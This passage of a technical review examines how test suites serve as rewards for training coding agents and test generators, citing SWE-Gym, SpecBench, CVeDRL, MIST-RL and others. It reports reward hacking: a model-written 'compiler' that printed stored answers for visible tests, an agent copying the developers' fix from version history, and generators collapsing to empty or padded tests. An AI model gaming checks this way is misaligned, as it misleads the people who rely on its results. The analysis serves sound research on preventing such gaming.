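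The gap between models trained on the original tasks and those trained on the audited tasks appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the models trained on the original tasks averaged 52.5 percent at step 30 but fell to 48.0 percent by step 80. Those trained on the audited tasks finished at 53.0 percent. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run, so it leaves out most of this decline.

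The evidence on filtering is weaker. One run on the filtered set ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain from the filtered set would be 2.3 points, more than from the original tasks but less than from the audited ones.

This experiment comes closer than the contest experiments to isolating false rejections, but the original and audited sets share only 314 tasks, and only 42 of the audited tasks have a repaired issue. The gain therefore comes mostly from replacing bad tasks. Part of it may also come from hard tasks that became useful, because the never-solved tasks in the audited set could be solved in principle. They supplied 6.9 percent of the mixed groups, compared with 2.6 percent for never-solved tasks in the original set. *The Verification Horizon* similarly reports that removing low-quality tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual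 and SWE-bench Pro but left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why stricter tests helped in one experiment and not the other

The tests for the audited tasks still accepted many wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different passing patches from the untrained model and counted 26.1 percent as false acceptances. They counted a patch only if both judging models rated it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3 percent were doubtful.

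The team turned these scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of patches from training, the new tests caught about a quarter of the false acceptances. Training with them lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.1 points and raised it on SWE-bench Pro by 1.1 points. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, and the gain on SWE-bench Pro depends on one run that scored 61.6 percent, while the other two scored about 55.

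| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with stricter tests | all 4,889 | 143 of 512 |
| Mistakes the new tests target | shortcuts and partial fixes | damage to behavior that worked before |
| Correct patches used to check the new tests | the reference | the reference and the model's other passing patches |
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Runs per version | 1 | 3 |
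| Length of training | at least 350 steps | 80 steps |

The first experiment changed far more of the reward than the second. It used only tasks whose old tests were known to accept a wrong patch, and it strengthened the tests for every task. In the second experiment, nearly three quarters of the tasks kept their old tests.

A cautious rule also limited the number of new tests in the second experiment. Each test had to accept every passing patch that hadn't been confirmed wrong. In one task from pydantic, a data-validation library, five of the seven passing patches were wrong. The team wrote five tests but discarded four because they rejected other patches whose correctness was uncertain. The remaining test caught one of the five wrong patches. The rule protects the acceptance rate, while the first experiment risked more false rejections to get much stricter tests.

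The tests used for the final comparison may hide some of the benefit too. SWE-bench Verified still accepts many wrong patches, so a model that stops writing them may not score any higher. The second version of SWE-bench Pro is cleaner. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, including 141 with unstated requirements. It removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of repairing them, because the engineers generally didn't write new tests. But the main search for such tasks compared the instructions, tests and reference patch without running anything, so it could easily have missed tests that look thorough but still accept a wrong patch.

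Weak final tests can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiment found a gain on SWE-bench Verified anyway. The second experiment also has direct evidence that the policy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from models trained with and without them. In the two runs they compared, training with the new tests raised the pass rate by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. Perhaps 80 steps were too few, or the policy can't easily learn to avoid so many different kinds of damage. The MBPP experiment also found almost no benefit from stricter tests, but its original tests falsely accepted far fewer programs.

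### Richer visible tests in SpecBench

Tests can also guide an agent without any training, if the agent sees them and keeps revising its program until it passes. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied this with 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is

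$$\text{gap} = \text{visible tests passed} - \text{held-out tests passed}$$

with both terms as percentages.

One agent's supposed C compiler looked up each visible test program in a 2,900-line table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected it over a real compiler from the same run, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, visible and held-out scores differed because the agent had built features that worked separately but not together.

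Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combined features, and later added combinations about as hard as the held-out ones. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. The database has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so that drop amounts to about three tests. The gap can also shrink because an agent passes fewer of the harder visible tests, even if its program is no better.

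Adding more tests of the same kind may still miss the same faults. The team also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of over 900 C programs but only 83.3 percent of SpecBench's held-out tests. It compiled nearly all valid programs correctly but also accepted many invalid ones, because the standard suite contained only valid programs.

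### Why training reward cannot rank reward suites

It is tempting to judge a reward suite by how much reward the policy earns with it. But the reward depends on the suite's errors as well as the policy's ability. If *p* is the share of correct programs among those the policy writes, *a* the suite's acceptance rate and *d* its detection rate on these programs, then

$$\text{average reward} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-d)$$

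Suppose half of the policy's programs are correct, and the suite accepts 80 percent of correct programs and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. The average reward is 55 percent. Rejecting 90 percent of wrong programs instead would lower the average to 45 percent, while accepting every correct program and still rejecting 70 percent of wrong ones would raise it to 65 percent. Both changes improve the suite, and the policy is the same in all three cases.

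Liu and colleagues call a training task mastered, and stop using it, once all eight attempts in a group succeed. With the stricter tests, the model had mastered 29.0 percent of its tasks by step 250, compared with 40.9 percent with the old tests. In another comparison, a model trained on tasks that had passed their audit had mastered 35.3 percent by the same step, while one trained mostly on tasks that had failed it had mastered 23.8 percent. The stricter tests and the better tasks both improved the score on SWE-bench Verified, even though the tests lowered the share of mastered tasks and the better tasks raised it.

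In the SWE-Gym experiment, the training reward was 60.6 percent on the filtered tasks, 57.8 percent on the audited tasks and 52.1 percent on the original tasks. But the filtered tasks produced the smallest average gain on new tasks. On the 143 tasks with added tests, the reward fell by about 13 points. Running the new tests on patches from models trained without them lowered the reward by about as much, so almost the entire drop came from stricter grading.

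Training reward can also be misleading within a single run. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks that had passed their audit. In their main run with this model, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points between steps 250 and 450, while the training reward hardly changed. They had counted mastered tasks as still solved, but when they retested a sample of them, the average reward had fallen from about 95 percent at step 350 to 85 percent at step 500.

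In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the project's version history still contained the developers' fix. The share of attempts that searched the later history rose from about 5 percent at step 10 to 99 percent by step 200, which raised the average reward by 30 points. Stricter tests wouldn't have prevented this, because a copy of the developers' fix is correct. The team had to delete the later history before each attempt.

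## Training test generators on these metrics, and how the metrics get gamed

Any score that a computer can calculate for a test suite can be used as a reward to train the model that writes it. Researchers have trained test generators this way on static properties of the test code, coverage, mutation score and the share of wrong programs the suite rejects. Most use GRPO, which compares several suites written for the same task.

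Much of the evidence for these scores comes from test suites that nobody had optimized to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, is usually shortened to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The 15 possible suites made from suite C's four tests show how this can happen. Across them, the correlation between statement coverage of P and the number of wrong programs rejected (out of W1 to W4) is 0.75. All 15 suites check every answer. Removing the assertions leaves their coverage unchanged, but they then reject none of the wrong programs. Across all 30 suites, with and without assertions, the correlation drops to 0.32. Rewarding a generator only for coverage doesn't favor suites that check their answers over those that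 don't. The correlation of 0.86 that Zhao and colleagues found between branch coverage and bug detection has the same limitation, because they prompted their models to write tests but didn't train them to raise coverage.

### Static properties

The cheapest reward doesn't require running the tests. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, trained Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, to write C# tests. In their method, RLSQM, a parser checks each test for properties such as containing an assertion or calling the method under test:

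$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the test has a syntax error} \\ \text{number of rewarded properties it has} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The share of tests with an assertion rose from 73.4 percent in the original model to 84.9 percent after fine-tuning on good examples, and to 92.8 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded assertions. The share of tests that call the method under test rose from 72.9 percent to 80.0 percent after fine-tuning, and to 90.9 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded those calls.

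A test can earn the full reward by calling the method and asserting a wrong answer, or by asserting that true is true. The formula allows both, but the team didn't run the tests, so we can't tell from the results how often this happened.

A different kind of degenerate test did appear when some models collapsed during training to a narrow range of outputs, such as empty tests. An empty test has no syntax errors, duplicate assertions or conditional logic, so it gets full marks whenever the reward is for the absence of a fault. The researchers avoided the collapsed models by choosing the checkpoint that did best on all the properties together. Properties outside the reward still suffered. The model rewarded for assertions wrote comments in 5.5 percent of its tests, down from 15.3 percent before reinforcement learning.

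### Coverage

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model with 0.6 billion parameters to write Python tests. Their first reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ 1 - 2 & \text{if the tests crash} \\ 1 - 1.5 & \text{if an assertion fails on the given program} \\ 1 + \text{branch coverage} & \text{if every test passes} \end{cases}$$

The format check requires a test class but doesn't require any assertions. Adding an assertion can only lower the reward, unless the call inside it reaches new code. Suppose the tests already cover every branch and each assertion has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. A suite with no assertions then earns 2 points, while a suite with one earns 1.75 on average and a suite with four earns 1.14 on average.

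CVeDRL did move in this direction, with its suites averaging 2.41 assertions on HumanEval+, compared with 4.38 for the untrained model. Shi and colleagues see this as reduced redundancy, and they too suggest that the model wrote fewer assertions because each one might fail. In one version of the training, strengthening the coverage reward raised coverage from 94.8 to 97.4 percent and cut the number of assertions from 3.64 to 2.75. The model still wrote some assertions, so the complete shortcut, suite A, remains theoretical here.

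The team observed another weakness directly. With the first reward, the model favored ordinary inputs and neglected boundary conditions. They therefore replaced coverage *c* with

$$\frac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}$$

which pays more for the last branches. With *α* = 3, going from 50 to 75 percent coverage adds 0.26 and going from 75 to 100 percent adds 0.56. This encourages a generator to add the tests for 1900 and 2000 that suite B lacks, but suite A still gets the maximum.

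The trained model's tests were also better for choosing among candidate programs, which the reward didn't measure. When they were used to choose among programs written by Llama3-8B, the chosen program was correct for 72.1 percent of HumanEval+ problems, compared with 55.8 percent using the untrained model's tests. Higher coverage may not explain most of this improvement, because the share of tests that passed on the given program also rose, from 34 to 86 percent. The penalties for failing tests probably contributed a lot to that rise.

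For hardware, Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026), in *CovR*, separate the inputs from the checking. The generator writes only the input signals for a chip design, and a separate reference model determines the correct outputs. If *F* is the score for correct format, *K* the score for successful compilation and execution, and *c* the average coverage, the reward is

$$r = F\,\bigl(w_1 + K\,(w_2 + w_3\,c)\bigr), \qquad w_1 < w_2 < w_3$$

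A generator never writes assertions here, so it can't gain anything by leaving them out. Even so, adding CovR to existing verification systems raised coverage by 18.95 percent but mutant detection by only 1.19 percent. It also exposed 4.46 percent more failures that had gone undetected.

### Mutation score

A reward based on mutation score does pay for assertions. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, begin with a simple version:

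$$r = 0.2 \times \text{share of tests that pass on the reference} + 0.8 \times \text{mutation score}$$

They give coverage no weight because they expect it to encourage assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code without checking the answer. They didn't test this prediction.

This simple reward raised the mutation score of Qwen3.5-4B on the ULT benchmark from 14.5 to 18.9 percent, while the average number of tests counted per suite rose from 2.53 to 3.43. Huang and colleagues interpret the higher count as bloat, but it may only mean that more of the suites ran after training. The count includes at most the first five tests of a suite, and the model wrote 12 to 16 tests per function both before and after training. An average of 2.53 therefore suggests that about half of the suites written before training were invalid and counted as having no tests.

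The clearest evidence of bloat comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, whose generator writes one test at a time. The reward for test *t* is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \text{a large penalty} & \text{if it fails on the reference} \\ -\rho_t & \text{if it kills no new mutant} \\ \alpha \times \text{quality} + \beta \times \text{newly killed mutants} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty *ρₜ* increases with each test, and mutants in complex code count for more. The quality term rewards specific assertions, but it is capped so that the generator can't keep raising its reward by adding more of them. When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty for redundant tests, the mutation score stayed high but the average suite grew from 6.14 to 14.20 tests. When the reward also counted mutants that earlier tests had already killed, the generator produced simple, repetitive tests, and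 its mutation score dropped from 74.0 to 65.1 percent.

One of the paper's examples is a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant skips the rotation by one position. The older generator CodeRM-8B tested it with `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which needs a different rotation, so the mutant survived. MIST-RL tested it with `[2, 1]` and killed it.

Ockhamareto writes the whole suite at once but also gives credit to individual tests. Each test's share is the fraction of mutants it is the first to kill. The method subtracts the suite's average share from each test's share, halves the result, and adds it to the advantage of that test's tokens. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, the average share is 14 percent, and the tests' tokens get an extra advantage of +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. A suite also earns a bonus if no other suite in its group beats it on the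 basic reward or the number of tests while at least matching it on the other.

Huang and colleagues trained the same model with the simple reward, with their own version of MIST-RL, and with Ockhamareto. The table shows the share of faulty programs that the first five tests caught:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Simple mutation reward | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
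| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| CodeContests | 11.6% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 44.6% |

The simple reward clearly helped only on ULT, which comes from the same public code collection as the training functions. The faulty programs in CodeContests are wrong submissions by people, while the other four benchmarks contain mutants made with the same tool used in training.

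CodeContests is the best available check on whether a generator has merely learned the mutation tool's operators. Such a generator would learn to catch `==` changed to `!=`, but it would get no reward for tests that target faults the tool never introduces.

The results show little sign of this problem. With Ockhamareto, the tests rejected nearly four times as many human mistakes, so most of what it learned must apply beyond the operators. With the simple reward, the tests rejected fewer human mistakes, but they also scored lower on TestGenEval-Lite, which used the same operators as training. Both drops are small and could be due to chance.

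Selecting correct programs is a harder check of a test generator than killing mutants. MIST-RL's mutation score on HumanEval+ was 28.5 percentage points higher than CodeRM-8B's. Using its tests to pick one of 10 candidate programs raised accuracy only from 45.7 to 48.8 percent, or 5 more of the 164 problems. With 20 candidates, the gain was 2 problems.

A generator could also raise its mutation score by choosing inputs that make mutants crash or run forever, but these experiments include no reported case of a generator learning to do this.

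The reward also encourages the Regression Only Trap, because Ockhamareto's generator sees the reference program and its tests should pass on that program. Copying the reference's behavior does no harm during training, when the references are supposed to be correct, but it would do harm if the generator later did the same with buggy code.

### Rejection of wrong programs

Rewarding a generator when its tests reject actual wrong programs avoids the question of whether mutants are realistic. But a reward based only on rejection would give a perfect score to a test that rejects every program. The two systems below therefore also run the tests on a reference solution.

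In UTRL, a method from Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a second model writes sample programs for each task. Tests that fail on the reference don't count toward rejection. If *V* is the number of valid tests and *n* the total number of tests, the reward is

$$r = 0.85 \times \text{share of samples that fail a valid test} + 0.15 \times \frac{V}{\max(n, 12)}$$

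Both parts of the second term were necessary. Without this term, more than half of the generated tests were invalid, compared with less than 35 percent in the full version. Ignoring invalid tests stops them from earning reward, but it doesn't train the generator to stop writing them.

The number 12 prevents a different shortcut. When Lee and colleagues divided by *n* alone, the generator ended up writing very few tests, all of them trivial. Dividing by *n* alone gives a single easy, correct test the full 0.15 points for validity, while the complete formula gives it only 0.0125.

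The first term still has a weakness because it counts every sample that fails, even if the sample is correct. If the reference is Q, a suite that requires an error on year 0 earns extra reward for rejecting P.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only programs that fail the dataset's own tests. Its method, Test Cases Scaling, generates one test at a time. The test earns 1 if the reference gives the expected output and a chosen wrong program doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Copying an example from the problem description also earns 0.

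This reward was almost always 0 when training began, so the first stage required only that the reference pass. Adding the model's own tests to the public ones raised the accuracy of choosing among 16 programs by 0.9 points after the first stage alone and by 3.1 points after both stages.

The reward counts a crash or timeout of the wrong program as success, which Xu and colleagues intended, since a correct program should do neither. But the reward formula doesn't check whether the input obeys the rules of the problem, so a generator could learn to use illegal inputs on which the reference and the wrong program return different outputs. I infer this from the formula; the experiments didn't measure it. Xu and colleagues say they avoided rewarding several tests at once because rewards based on the number or accuracy of tests are easy to game. UTRL's collapse without the minimum of 12 supports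 the concern about accuracy.

UTRL also improved a result that wasn't part of its reward. When the trained model's tests were used to choose one of 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B, the chosen program was correct 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent using the untrained model's tests and 20.3 percent using the dataset's official tests.

### Suites A to D under each reward

The table compares four rewards on the leap-year suites: the two-property version of RLSQM (an assertion and a call to the function), CVeDRL's first reward, the simple mutation reward and UTRL. For UTRL, the sampled programs are P, Q and W1 to W4. The calculations treat an expected error as an ordinary output and ignore mutants killed only by an invalid test.

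| Reward | Reference program | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static properties | none | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | P | 2 | 1.50 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Coverage | Q | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Mutation score | P | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Mutation score | Q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rejection | P | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Rejection | Q | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Static properties can't distinguish the weak suite B from the good suite C. Coverage can't distinguish C from suite A, which checks nothing, but the mutation and rejection rewards both rank A last.

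Suite D is harder to deal with. If the reference is Q, D gets the highest score under all three rewards that involve running the tests, although it rejects the correct program P. Training could then teach the generator to test peculiarities of the reference.

With P as the reference, D's bad test lowers its score by only 0.04 points under the mutation reward, and not at all under the rejection reward. A penalty this small can make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a suite has four correct tests, and a fifth would kill another 10 percent of the mutants if its expected answer is right. Adding the fifth test raises the suite's score by 0.08 points if the answer is right and lowers it by 0.04 if the answer is wrong, so it raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than a one in three chance of being right.

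That may help explain why only 68.8 percent of Ockhamareto's tests on ULT were correct, counting suites that didn't run as zero. About 85 percent of its suites ran, so roughly 81 percent of the tests in those suites were correct. With three tests per suite and independent errors, the reference code would pass only about half of the suites that run. Anyone using them as reward suites would first have to delete the tests that the reference code fails.

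### Predicting the reward without running the tests

Running tests on hundreds of mutants is slow, so RM-RF, a reward model for unit tests, estimates from the code alone whether added tests would increase coverage or kill more mutants. RLSQM also trained a model to predict its reward, although its parser could calculate the exact score with little compute.

A predicted reward has the weaknesses of the original measure plus the predictor's own errors. Suppose 10 percent of added tests are useful, meaning they kill a new mutant, and a predictor accepts 80 percent of the useful tests and 10 percent of the useless ones. Of every 100 tests, it accepts 8 useful and 9 useless ones, so more than half of the accepted tests are useless. Training on these predictions could make such tests more common, and the generator would never get a result from running the mutants to correct the mistake.

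Predictions are safer for deciding which tests to run first, because the actual result still determines the reward. A wrong prediction wastes some computing time or delays a useful test.

### Comparing the defenses

Requiring tests to pass on a reference solution is the most important safeguard, because without it a test that rejects every program could earn reward. How strictly a method enforces this requirement also matters. Test Cases Scaling gives no reward to a test that fails on the reference, while the simple mutation reward deducts a few hundredths of a point.

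Even a strict check accepts D if Q is the only reference, so it is safer to require several correct programs to pass. Hiding the reference from the generator also helps. UTRL's generator receives only the task description, so it has to derive the expected answers from that instead of copying them from the code.

A test generator has a harder time specializing in a fixed set of wrong programs if the set changes during training. Ockhamareto uses the same mutants for a function throughout training, while Test Cases Scaling takes wrong programs from recent training steps. UTRL trains its program writer to pass the generated tests, then resumes training the test generator against the new programs.

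After one such update, the share of programs that UTRL's tests rejected fell from 62.6 to 37.5 percent. Further training raised it to 44.7 percent. The second round improved the choice among candidate programs by about 0.5 to 1.4 points, although the generator had trained for longer by then. A third round brought no notable improvement.

The initial fall doesn't mean that the tests got worse. As the program writer improves, it produces more correct programs, which a good suite should accept. UTRL also rewards rejecting these programs, so the incentive to write tests like the one for year 0 may grow. Using only programs confirmed to be wrong, as Test Cases Scaling does, reduces this problem.

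Credit for individual tests mainly prevents padding. On ULT, removing it from Ockhamareto lowered the mutation score from 49.9 to 41.2 percent and increased the average number of tests from 2.60 to 3.07. However, removing it also raised the share of correct tests from 68.8 to 77.1 percent.

This credit also depends on which mutants are in the pool. If suite C's tests run in the order 1900, 2000, 2024 and 2023, the first three kill all five killable mutants of P, so MIST-RL would penalize the test for 2023 as redundant. But a program that returns `True` for every year except 1900 passes the first three tests, and only the test for 2023 rejects it. Before deleting tests that kill no new mutants, a developer could run them on a separate set of real wrong programs not used in training.
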